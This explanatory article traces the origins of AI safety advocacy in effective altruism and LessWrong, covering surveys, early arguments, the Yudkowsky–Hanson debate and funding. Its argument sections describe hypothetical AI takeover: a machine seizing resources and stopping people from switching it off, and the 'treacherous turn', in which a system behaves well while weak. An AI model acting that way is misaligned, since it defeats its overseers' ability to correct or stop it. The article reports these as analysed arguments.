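# Effective altruism, LessWrong and the origins of AI safety advocacy

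## The two communities and three versions of the claim

Effective altruism and the rationalist community are two overlapping movements whose members organised, funded and staffed much of the early work on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI). Effective altruists try to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Rationalists, who gathered around the website LessWrong, try to reason better, and have worried about advanced AI from the start. Both movements took shape around 2010, but for years few people outside technology and philosophy had heard of them. In 2026 they became a political issue in the United States. Members of the Trump administration and some well-known investors argued that public alarm about AI traces back to these communities and should be largely discounted for that reason. Others replied that these critics were attacking a caricature.

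### Effective altruism

The philosopher Peter Singer made the founding argument of effective altruism (EA) in 1972. He argued that someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it ruins a good suit. If distance makes no moral difference, then people with money to spare owe as much to strangers dying of poverty abroad. EA adds the question of which use of the money helps most.

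Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, calculated what his own donations could achieve. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, an article on the movement's main discussion site, he found that one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24. A professor who kept living like a student could therefore give roughly £1 million over a lifetime, enough for some 42,000 cures. In November 2009 Ord, William MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give at least a tenth of their income.

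The name came two years later. Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, a new project that advised people on socially beneficial careers, wanted an umbrella charity so that they could employ staff. Seventeen members voted on a name for it and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism" (CEA). The organisers had not meant CEA to be public-facing, but the phrase "effective altruism" caught on.

Effective altruists choose causes by estimating how much good they can do, and the causes vary widely: global poverty, factory-farmed animals, and global catastrophes, including those involving AI. When organisers first surveyed the movement, in 2014, 71% of respondents supported work on global poverty and 54% supported at least one of "far future", "AI risk" and "x-risk" (short for existential risk). Ten years later the balance had shifted, though less than the public argument might suggest. Ballan's *Which cause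 areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises the answers of about 1,850 people to the 2024 EA Survey. Around 70% rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and around 70% gave global health and poverty the same rating. Asked how the movement should divide its resources, respondents on average gave 36.6% to helping people in the near term, 35.0% to the long-run future and 24.3% to animals. The most engaged members gave more to the long-run future (38.9%) than to people in the near term (29.6%). Respondents who deferred more to mainstream experts tended to rank AI risks lower.

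Zachary Robinson, who heads CEA, concedes that AI safety now gets the most emphasis. But he said in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety", and that global health has for many years received much more money than AI.

### The rationalist community

The rationalist community grew out of blogs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, published a long series of essays on reasoning at the blog Overcoming Bias. LessWrong grew out of those essays in 2009. The name "rationalist" describes what its readers were trying to become. They study errors such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. They also practise calibration, which means matching their stated confidence to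 how often they turn out to be right. Some go to local meetups or to workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality. In LessWrong's volunteer-run 2024 census, 22% of respondents had found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan novel.

Effective altruists are expected to give money or consider a change of career, whereas a rationalist can be in good standing without giving anything to anyone. The two groups also differ politically. In the 2024 EA Survey, 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left and 7.3% chose "libertarian". In the LessWrong census of the same year, which used a different list of labels, 27.5% chose "libertarian". Not everyone on LessWrong is there for the AI. In the 2024 census, 47.3% of respondents said they did not belong to the AI alignment community, the people trying to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend.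 The census organiser says he tunes out most of the AI posts.

### Existential risk, AI safety and longtermism

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A plague that killed a tenth of the world's population would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. The term can cover ordinary failures, but in the dispute over EA it mostly refers to preventing catastrophe or loss of control, where a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it.

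Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. Suppose a trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save a million lives in expectation, more than most charities could hope to save. Critics of longtermism distrust such calculations, but the fear of AI does not depend on them, and refuting longtermism would not settle whether AI is dangerous. Extinction would also kill the eight billion or so people now alive, which is reason enough to want to avoid it even for someone who cares nothing for future generations.

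### How many people, and how much overlap

Neither community keeps a membership roll, so every figure for its size is an estimate. The usual one for EA dates from 2019 and comes from David Moss of Rethink Priorities, which runs the EA Survey. In that year's survey, 926 people rated themselves in the top two of five levels of engagement. Moss judged, from partial outside evidence, that the survey had reached about 40% of such people, which implies a total of 2,315. If it had reached only 30%, the total would be almost 3,100. He estimated the whole active community at 6,500, with a range of 4,700 to 10,000.

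The trend since then is less clear. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been EA's best-known donor, was later convicted of fraud. The number of people answering the EA Survey's question on gender, a fair proxy for turnout, fell from 3,245 in 2022 to 1,916 in 2024. CEA reports that engagement with its programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025, after two years of moderate decline. That figure covers only people using CEA's own events and services, and growth is one of CEA's goals.

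LessWrong's numbers are even less reliable. Its census drew 3,083 people in 2016, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024, and the organiser attributed the last drop partly to having publicised it less during a busy December. By comparison, *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports 5,975 responses to the reader survey of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog and LessWrong's largest neighbour. The LessWrong census is also deliberately broad. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) invites people who consider themselves only "rationalist adjacent", partly because they make a useful control group. In 2024 only 45.5% of respondents called themselves members of the LessWrong community without qualification; 42.4% chose "sorta" and 12.1% said no.

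In the 2016 LessWrong survey, 664 of 3,060 respondents (21.7%) called themselves effective altruists. When asked whether they belonged to the EA community, 28.2% of respondents said yes in 2023 and 26.0% (69 of 265) said yes in 2024, when another 30.6% answered "sorta". These figures don't reliably show a trend. Even a random sample of 265 would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, and the 2024 respondents were volunteers, half of whom had taken the survey before.

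Among effective altruists, the connection to LessWrong has loosened. In 2014, 39.1% of respondents to the EA Survey had first heard of the movement through LessWrong. By 2024 the share was in single digits, although about a fifth still named the site as important in getting them involved. How the survey recruits respondents can substantially affect such figures. In 2024, one respondent in seven came through a link on the blog Astral Codex Ten, and excluding them lowers the share who called that blog important to their involvement from 25.4% to 16.8%.

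The news agency AFP wrote in an October 2026 explainer that the two movements "overlap heavily in membership and ideas". That seems right for ideas. For membership, it depends on whether one counts the "sortas", who feel some attachment to effective altruism. About a quarter of LessWrong's survey respondents are effective altruists outright, and more than half are if the sortas are included.

### Three claims that travel together

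The same explainer reports that many in the Trump administration believe EA fuels "unfounded and exaggerated fears" about AI. This criticism concerns both who spreads the fears and whether they are correct. Public argument usually runs these questions together, though evidence that would settle one has little bearing on the other. It helps to separate three claims.

The origin claim is that organised concern about AI catastrophe began in these communities and spread from them. The evidence for it is historical and includes who published which argument when, who founded and funded the first research groups, and where later converts say they picked up the idea. Warnings, particularly early ones, from people with no connection to either community would count against it. A stronger form of the claim is that hardly anyone would be worried today without these communities. This is harder to establish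 because it concerns a history that did not happen. Not everyone who makes the origin claim is hostile to the communities. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher whom AFP interviewed at an EA conference in New York, holds the strong form and means it as praise. "Without those pioneers", he said, nobody would take the issue very seriously even now.

The ties claim holds that people from these communities occupy many influential posts in AI companies, evaluators (the bodies that test AI models), government and the press. The evidence is a count of those people, which requires a definition of a tie and the total number of posts. Ten effective altruists on a safety team of twelve would mean something different from ten on a team of two hundred. Defining a tie is harder than finding the total, because a tie can be anything from declared membership to a shared employer. Dario Amodei, chief executive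 of the AI company Anthropic, says he is not part of EA. AFP notes that he also once shared a home with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the EA charity evaluator GiveWell, who is now married to Amodei's sister and co-founder, Daniela. A researcher could fairly record those ties, but they are weak evidence of what Amodei believes and no evidence of what he would have believed without them. A count of posts also doesn't show how people used them.

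The dismissal claim is that warnings about AI deserve little or no belief because of the origin or the ties. Critics often imply it while making one of the other two claims. When David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA-linked organisations pushing for regulation, he appears to be making a claim about ties, but the word "doomer" also implies dismissal. To support the dismissal claim directly, a critic would need evidence that the arguments for AI danger are flawed, that the people making them have a record of failed predictions, or that they hold the view for money, status or fellowship regardless of the facts. Rejecting the warnings solely because of their source is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy: judging a belief by its origin rather than the reasons for it.

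Shared origins and social ties among people who warn of a danger are a limited reason to give their agreement less weight. Suppose that hearing one informed person's warning doubles the odds a listener gives the danger. Ten people who reached the warning independently would then multiply those odds by 1,024, while ten who took it from the same essays and did no checking of their own would only double them. So a listener who learns that the experts giving the warning read the same work and have the same friends has good reason not to count each expert as separate evidence. This removes the extra weight of their numbers, but it does not make the danger less likely than it seemed before anyone spoke.

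A hypothetical case shows that some of these claims can be true without the others. An anglers' club is the first to say that there is lead in a town's river. The club pays for the early tests, and over the next fifteen years its members find jobs at the water authority, the testing laboratory and the local newspaper. The origin claim and the ties claim are both true of this town, but whether anyone should drink the water depends on the lead in it. A sensible resident might ask for a second test from a laboratory with no anglers on the staff. If that test also found lead, the club's history would no longer matter to whether the water is safe to drink.

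The second test is harder to get with AI, because nobody can sample a catastrophe that has not happened. People who cannot follow the technical arguments have to rely on the judgement of those who can, so it matters a good deal to them how many of the worried experts reached that view independently.

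## How the argument about dangerous AI formed online and became a charitable cause

The people who first built a movement around the dangers of superhuman AI had started out trying to create such AI. In the 1990s they met on mailing lists for transhumanists, who hope that technology will free people from ageing, death and the limits of the human brain. Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson all wrote to the best known of these, the Extropians list. Bostrom later became the main academic proponent of the argument that AI is dangerous, and Hanson became one of its most persistent critics.

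### In a hurry for the singularity

One of the subscribers' favourite subjects was the singularity, the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and the future becomes impossible to predict. The mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge had popularised the word. In *The Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He drew on the statistician I. J. Good, who had described a machine that designs better machines. Vinge thought such a machine would not be humanity's tool, just as people are not the tools of rabbits.

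Some of his readers were eager for the singularity. In *Sites*, a message he sent to the Extropians list at seventeen, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web page that offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible.

Three years later, in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed building a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself. It would use each gain in intelligence to make a better redesign, until it passed the human level. His target date was 2010, though he preferred 2005. He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, was more likely than AI or any other technology to wipe out humanity, probably in a war. He wanted to build a superhuman intelligence first because it might prevent that.

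Yudkowsky expected much of the public to recoil from the plan, and wrote that supporters should be ready to oppose or evade regulation of AI research. He thought some laws might even force the project to move to Australia or China. He proposed a non-profit Singularity Institute, starting with one or two full-time developers, and hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would support the cause. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, he founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, and the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn became key funders of the early field. The institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

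### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

The plan did not specify what the finished machine would do. Yudkowsky expected it to improve itself until it could decide for itself. He assumed at the time that a mind far wiser than ours would find out what was worth doing and do it, which would leave its builders little to worry about except building it quickly.

Yudkowsky abandoned the assumption in stages. In June 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, about how to give a machine goals that are good for people, but he still regarded this as a precaution. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) credits the final break to a science-fiction story he was trying to write. It featured a physical effect that forced a particular outcome. If C had to happen, then B, which leads to C, had to happen first, and A before that. The effect steered events without a mind, as natural selection does when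 it produces eyes and wings. He concluded that both, along with human intelligence, were "optimisation processes", which push the future into a narrow range of outcomes.

On this view, one part of an intelligent machine predicts what each available action would lead to, and another part, the utility function, scores the results. The machine then takes the action with the best score. With a different utility function, it would be just as good at bringing about a different future, even one that people hated.

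Yudkowsky then looked back at an AI he had designed in 1997 and decided that it would have wiped out the human species. He dates this conclusion to late 2002 in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, another of his 2008 posts. As far as the design made sense at all, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose equipment, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

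Yudkowsky wrote these recollections about six years after the event, when he had a cause to promote. He warns that he no longer remembers the order in which things happened, and one reader replied that the change had mostly come a year earlier. His starting point is much better documented, because the texts of 1996 and 1999 survive. They also show that he changed little of the scenario. In 1999 he already imagined a single machine that would improve itself until it determined what happened next. By 2003 he expected the same machine to kill everyone unless its builders had first solved the problem of its goals. This conclusion wrecked his own plan, so hostility to technology is a poor explanation of how he reached it, though a sceptic might say he had only inverted his old utopia.

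Yudkowsky still wanted to build AI. The institute's official purpose until 2006 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, and he wanted to find a safe design before anyone built a powerful one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that this would fail. Legg wrote that researchers who studied safety without a concrete design would miss important things. They would also take so long that someone less careful would build the first powerful system before they finished, and their work would make no difference. He preferred to make that first system as safe as possible, even without a guarantee. Yudkowsky replied that good goals were not a module to add to a finished machine, and that his rivals had not understood even basic problems that looked lethal to him.

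### The argument, premise by premise

Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky used it to make his case that AI could be dangerous. Over the next eight years, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others developed that case into an argument and named its parts.

The argument begins with the *intelligence explosion*. Designing AI systems takes intelligence, so a system that is better at it than people could improve its own design, and the improved system could do so again. Whether this process runs away depends on how each gain compares with the one before. If the first redesign raises a system's ability by 10 points and each later one yields half the previous gain (10, then 5, then 2.5), the total gain never passes 20 points. If each redesign instead yields 1.2 times the previous gain, the twentieth alone adds about 320 points and the total grows without limit. An intelligence explosion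 requires growing gains like these, at least until the system is far beyond human ability. Yudkowsky himself still listed whether this would happen as an open problem in 2013.

According to Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, an intelligence explosion need not produce good aims, because almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, if a machine is superb at raising some quantity, reversing the sign in its goal would make it equally good at lowering that quantity. Bostrom's best-known illustration, from 2003, is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Some philosophers object that a fully rational mind would recognise moral truths and act on them, which is roughly what Yudkowsky had believed in the 1990s. Even if correct, the thesis shows only that an intelligent machine with terrible goals is possible, not how likely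 engineers are to build one.

The third premise, *instrumental convergence*, is that some subgoals are useful for almost any aim, so even an AI with a pointless goal might be dangerous. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently advanced AI would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, and Bostrom later defended a version of the claim. For example, a system built to calculate as many digits of pi as it can would calculate more with extra computers and none if someone switched it off. If it were a capable planner, it would therefore have reason to seize computers and prevent anyone from reaching the switch. It could harm people by taking things they depend on, even if it didn't hate them.

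This reasoning assumes the machine will pursue a goal as far as it can. The commenter Roko challenged that assumption in a comment on *My Naturalistic Awakening*. He saw no evidence that minds that can modify themselves end up maximising a utility function, and he thought it dangerous to commit to building a maximiser merely because the mathematics was simple. Yudkowsky agreed that people are not maximisers of this kind but stood by the general insight.

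The three premises lead to catastrophe only if the builders also fail to give the system goals people can live with and nobody can correct the mistake in time. Yudkowsky thought failure likely because human values are complicated and a small omission could be fatal. He thought correction unlikely because the explosion would be fast and would happen in one place, which Hanson disputed.

### Hanson's objection

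The two men debated the question on Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought that an AI built by a small team might go from below human ability to far above it within weeks or even hours, and then overpower the rest of the world. His favourite comparison was between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are only a few times larger and built on much the same plan, but humans went to the Moon, so a few further improvements to a mind's design might make it far more capable. An AI might also be able to rewrite its own mind, which no human has ever been able to do.

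Hanson's main objection was that progress does not come in large jumps. Economies grow through many small innovations made by many people, who copy, sell and steal one another's ideas. A team with one insight would still lack all the others, and rivals would soon have its insight too. Hanson saw no reason for AI to be different. A machine in a basement would have to improve itself faster than the rest of the world could improve everything else, and the rest of the world would be using AI too.

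Hanson expected machines able to replace human workers to speed up growth enormously, perhaps until the world economy doubled every month or so. He compared this to the beginnings of farming and industry, which transformed whole societies without giving any one farm or factory control of the world. The dispute was therefore about whether one system would pull far ahead or many would advance together. If many did, no single utility function would determine humanity's future, and people would have more chances to notice errors. That would weaken the extinction argument considerably, though a world in which machines do nearly everything could still go badly for people.

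Yudkowsky had once held a view similar to Hanson's. In 1999 he thought a true mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget to build, and he proposed creating an open-source industry to share the work. After founding the institute, he added a note that a private research team might manage it, because he now understood seed AI better. Neither man persuaded the other in 2008, and nobody had data that could settle the question.

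### From blog posts to a book

LessWrong opened a few months later and became a permanent forum for the argument, but outsiders disliked the style in which the argument was written. In 2007 Carl Shulman, later an influential thinker in EA, had written on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians, that an AI with badly specified goals was the largest existential risk. He planned to earn a high income and spend most of it on the problem. He recommended two articles by Yudkowsky. Jason Matheny, a public-health researcher, was inclined to agree but asked for something more rigorous. He had forwarded some of Yudkowsky's essays to others, who were unimpressed by their informality.

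Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, according to the *Timeline of effective altruism*. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* presented the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, and discussed at length how fast an AI might improve. It also described a "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to resist. If this can happen, a system's good behaviour in tests is poor evidence that it is safe.

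Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* reached people who did not read LessWrong. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were speaking about the danger from AI by the end of that year. The Singularity Institute had already sold the "Singularity" brand and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A reader who came to the subject in 2014 could easily miss its transhumanist past.

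### How a movement known for malaria nets took it up

People who cared about AI and people who cared about charity met through the same websites. Sinick (2013) describes his own case in *A personal history of involvement with effective altruism*. He was a mathematician who followed the charity evaluator GiveWell, and in early 2010 a fellow utilitarian pointed him to Scott Alexander's posts on LessWrong. Through the site he met Nick Beckstead, who later wrote a philosophy thesis on the importance of the far future. LessWrong members also wrote about charity. In December 2010, one member ran a contest for the best explanation of efficient charity, which Alexander won (Kaufman, 2023, *When Did EA Start?*).

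Effective altruists had a test for comparing causes, and it suited AI well. They ask how large a problem is, how neglected, and how tractable. In the form that became standard, these are three factors whose product is the good an extra dollar does:

- scale: the good done by solving one per cent of the problem;
- tractability: the percentage of the problem solved for each one per cent of extra resources;
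- neglectedness: the percentage by which one extra dollar increases the resources.

If one field receives $1 billion a year and another $10 million, a gift of $1 million increases the first by 0.1% and the second by 10%. If the two problems are equally large and tractable, the gift does a hundred times as much good in the second field. The neglected problem could therefore be a hundred times less tractable and still be as good a choice. In 2012 only a handful of people worked on the dangers of advanced AI, so the field scored very well on neglect.

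On scale it scored even better, at least for those who count future generations. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that every delay in settling the stars forfeits an immense number of happy lives. He drew the conclusion that safety matters far more than speed, because a delay costs only a sliver of the future and extinction costs all of it. In 2013 he put a number on this without assuming any settlement of space. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living a hundred years, then the number of future lives is

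10^9 people × 10^9 years ÷ 10^2 years per life = 10^16 lives.

Now suppose that some action cuts the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point. One percentage point is 10^-2 and a millionth of that is 10^-8. The expected gain is

10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives,

or a hundred million. If a malaria charity can save a life for $5,000, it would need $500 billion to do as much.

In *Against longtermism* (2020), Vaden Masrani objects that, with small changes to the numbers, this kind of reasoning can be used to justify defunding any charitable cause. Nobody can measure a change in risk of one part in a hundred million. A donor could as easily guess 10^-12 as 10^-8, which would cut the estimate from a hundred million lives to ten thousand.

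A reader of Yudkowsky's had made a similar complaint in 2008, comparing the case for work on AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely he is. Another reader answered that Pascal's argument fails because a god who rewards unbelief is about as likely as one who punishes it, and that there is no such symmetry with AI. The Singularity Institute's history casts some doubt on that answer. In 2000 a donor who wanted to reduce the risk of extinction could have given money to speed up the seed AI. If Yudkowsky's later view was right, the gift would have raised the risk, and by Bostrom's arithmetic the loss would have been as enormous as the gain the donor hoped for. The calculation shows how much is at stake if an action works, but not whether it will work. Karnofsky concentrated his criticism on this second question, known as tractability.

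### Karnofsky's criticism and his reversal

Karnofsky (2016) recalls that he encountered the argument in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, through people who later became part of EA. He found it fascinating, and he accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible in principle and that nothing guaranteed it would be friendly. But he did not think donors should support the Singularity Institute, and in May 2012 he explained why in a long post on LessWrong.

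One of his objections was that the institute's own project looked dangerous. If even a slight error in a supposedly friendly utility function would make a machine built to maximise it catastrophic, then trying to write the perfect function was reckless. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. Google Maps works out a good route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. A very powerful AI might likewise be a "tool" that reports its results, instead of an "agent" that acts on them.

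Karnofsky also argued that the predicted catastrophe required more things to go wrong than the people predicting it had noticed. If, hypothetically, it required five steps and each was 70% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all five happening would be about 17%, which would still be an alarming chance of extinction. Finally, he saw little sign that the institute's staff were unusually capable, since they had few impressive endorsements and little to show for their work.

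Issa Rice, who had found EA through LessWrong, recalls on his page *Effective altruism* that the post became the most upvoted in the site's history. Yudkowsky replied to the tool argument in particular, writing that a program that searches through possible plans and recommends the best needs some standard of "best". If that standard is wrong and the plan is too complicated for people to check, they may carry out a disastrous plan themselves.

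By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind, and he published his reasons. He had doubted the danger mainly because so few specialists in AI seemed to worry about it. He had guessed that they had good answers, probably including the difference between tools and agents, but did not bother to argue with amateurs. As he got to know researchers in the field, he found that they had mostly not thought about the question. The reception of *Superintelligence* and reports from a conference in Puerto Rico also impressed him. In May 2016 he estimated at least a 10% chance that "transformative" AI, which would change the world as much as the industrial revolution, would arrive within twenty years.

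Karnofsky, the most prominent critic within EA's own ranks, changed his mind partly because of evidence about people, including experts' lack of a rebuttal. That lack removes a reason to doubt the argument but adds little positive support. He was also by then close to many of the people who believed the argument, and in the same 2016 essay he described how much warmer he had become towards the EA community. On the other hand, he had criticised the institute publicly and in detail, and standing by that criticism would have been more comfortable.

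### The cause becomes official

The Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and others, had organised the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015. Leading AI researchers from academia and industry met people from the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI there. An open letter followed, calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Thousands of people signed it, many of them AI researchers. The letter was mild and did not predict extinction, but researchers could now take an interest in the subject without joining either community.

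The money came soon afterwards from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who had been working with GiveWell since 2011 on how to give away their fortune. The partnership became Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, and in 2016 it made AI safety one of its priorities.

The advice to individuals changed at about the same time. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had become known for recommending "earning to give", which meant taking a job in banking, say, and donating much of the salary. According to EA Forum contributors, EA organisations began to play this down around 2015, because billionaires had supplied money and there were too few people to do the work. AI safety especially needed people with technical training, so a student who asked how to do the most good might now be told to study machine learning. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective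 Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, found that AI and other existential risks had consistently topped 80,000 Hours' list of the most pressing problems since 2016.

Much of the detailed checking came later. In 2019 Open Philanthropy was assembling a team to examine the beliefs behind its spending on AI. Carlsmith (2025) recalls in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that an early summary of the hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The team and its colleagues produced long reports on when powerful AI might arrive, how quickly it might improve, what it might do to economic growth, and whether it might seek power. They modeled the reports on GiveWell's public write-ups on malaria nets, so that readers who did not trust the staff could follow the reasoning and point out mistakes. That is a better standard than the blog posts of 2008 had met. Still,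 Open Philanthropy was not an independent judge, because it had committed itself to the cause three years before the project started and was examining its own decision.

### Was AI a late diversion?

Critics of EA often say the movement strayed from its original purpose. According to a 2022 essay in Salon, for example, effective altruists first worked to relieve global poverty, but over time a growing number turned to the survival of humanity or its "posthuman descendants" over millions or even trillions of years.

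Funding patterns are fairly consistent with this account. According to the EA Forum history, GiveWell funded only global health and development before 2014, but work on existential risk and the long-term future received 34.3% of EA funding in 2022. Some members also changed their focus, with 22% of respondents to the 2019 EA Survey having switched to these causes from another cause since joining.

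Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, calls this a revisionist history. She argues that leading members cared about AI and existential risk from the start but presented the movement to the public as a campaign against poverty. Her evidence is 4,836 texts, most from the movement's own forums and organisations. Ord was already working with Bostrom in 2004, and was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2007 when he had the idea for Giving What We Can. Bostrom helped make its first logo. Beckstead wrote about existential risk while leading the first American chapter of Giving What We Can, but spoke to the press about poverty. In 2012 MacAskill noted approvingly that new effective altruists tended to begin with poverty or animals and often came to accept the arguments about existential risk.

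Gleiberman shows convincingly that the leaders were interested in AI before 2015. Her claim that they used a strategy of ambiguity is less convincing. They discussed their aims on public forums under their own names, which people who hide their aims do not usually do, and she herself writes that the agenda was "hidden in plain sight". She did not interview members because she feared rehearsed answers. The poverty work was genuine. The members of Giving What We Can originally pledged their money specifically to fight poverty in developing countries, as Kaufman also points out, and GiveWell's donors paid for mosquito nets. Gleiberman accepts that the people involved sincerely believe they are doing good. A newcomer in 2012 could fairly complain that the introductory talk covered only part of what the speakers cared about.

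*Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (Anthis, 2022) describes EA as four overlapping groups that came together between 2008 and 2012: the Singularity Institute with LessWrong, which was the oldest; GiveWell and its donors; the utilitarians of Felicifia, where Jacy Reese Anthis took part in the early discussions; and the Oxford group around Ord and MacAskill. The first group had worried about AI for years before anyone used the name "effective altruism", while GiveWell's founders had started with malaria and schools. The Oxford group founded most of the movement's central organisations, and several of its members were involved with both. Whether AI was part of EA from the beginning therefore depends on which group one means.

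Transhumanists and rationalists had nearly completed the argument that AI might destroy humanity before effective altruists adopted it. Effective altruists then contributed a method for ranking causes, a large donor and a supply of graduates looking for useful careers. It is harder to say whether the argument would have found such backing without them. Anthis considers it extremely difficult to judge even which of the four groups EA itself could have done without.

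## Grants and posts in research groups, government and the press

The world spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017, and in 2023 Open Philanthropy alone spent five times as much. Both figures appear in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, an EA Forum post, updated in January 2025, that adds up grants from the funders' own databases. The post covers only work on risks from advanced AI, such as extinction, and leaves out research on bias, privacy or the labour market.

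### The main funders

Four funds appear most often in these records.

| Fund | Total for AI safety | In 2023 | Median grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $336 million since 2017 | $46 million | $257,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $53 million since 2019 | $30 million | $100,000 |
| FTX Future Fund | $32 million, February to August 2022 | closed | – |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $10 million since 2017 | $4.3 million | $25,000 |

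By about 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had devoted roughly 12% of all its giving to AI safety. Its average grant in the field was $1.67 million, more than six times the median, so a few very large grants made up much of the total.

Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune as a co-founder of Skype, supplies most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Its spending on AI safety jumped in 2023, and AI has remained its main focus. In its 2025 round it recommended grants to 89 organisations, and 86% of the funding was for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

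Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and spent quickly on a wide range of projects. It gave $5 million to Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, $1.5 million to the Cornell mathematician Lionel Levine for theoretical work on alignment, and $30,000 for prizes at a computer-vision conference. FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, and many recipients had to return money received after 11 August. The $32 million therefore excludes grants made after 1 August, but it may still be too high if the fund never paid some of the earlier ones.

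The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, often to individuals who want to study or do research for a few months. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of its money in 2022, so the fund is less independent of the other funders than it appears in the table.

### How much of the field they pay for

The 2023 figures in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* add up to about $93 million from outside the AI companies. Open Philanthropy provided roughly half of this and SFF roughly a third. The total includes grants from the three funds still open, about $11 million that came through universities and the US National Science Foundation, and perhaps $2 million from individual donors.

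A more recent estimate comes from Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site and a weak source. It estimates that Coefficient Giving provides $65 million a year, about 55% of the total, SFF $30 million, about 25%, and Tallinn another $10 million directly. The percentages fit only the low end of the site's range for the whole field, $120 million to $150 million. At the high end, Coefficient Giving's share would be 43%. The two estimates agree fairly well, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they probably rest on some of the same grant records.

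In both estimates, about four-fifths of the funding for work that companies do not pay for themselves comes from two fortunes. This concentration is unusual, and it supports the claim about ties better than any list of names does. But the result depends heavily on leaving out governments. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million, worth about $125 million, for a taskforce on advanced AI models. Counting all of it as AI safety money for a single year would cut the two funders' combined share from about 80% to about 35%. The true effect was smaller, because the government did not spend the whole sum in 2023 and not all of it went to work on catastrophic risks.

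Companies also fund safety work. By the post's estimate, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a smaller firm, Conjecture, together spent about $32 million a year on their safety teams. The figure comes from multiplying guesses at each team's size by typical salaries, then doubling the result for overheads. Anthropic had 164 employees at the time. The companies have grown so much since then that philanthropists' share of all AI safety work, inside and outside the companies, must now be considerably smaller.

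### What a grant can show

A grant is good evidence of what the donor wanted to happen, and it lets the recipient do work that would otherwise have needed other funding. It is much weaker evidence that the money changed the recipient's opinions, because donors look for people who already agree with them. For example, a grant received in 2018 cannot explain why a researcher already feared AI in 2015.

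Comparing, a few years later, the applicants who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly missed them could help to separate the two effects. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted about 19% of proposals in one round in 2021 and 54% in another, so many applicants must have narrowly missed out. If the unsuccessful ones had mostly left the field, the money made a large difference to who works on AI safety. If the successful ones had also become more worried about AI than the others, that would suggest funding changes beliefs as well as careers.

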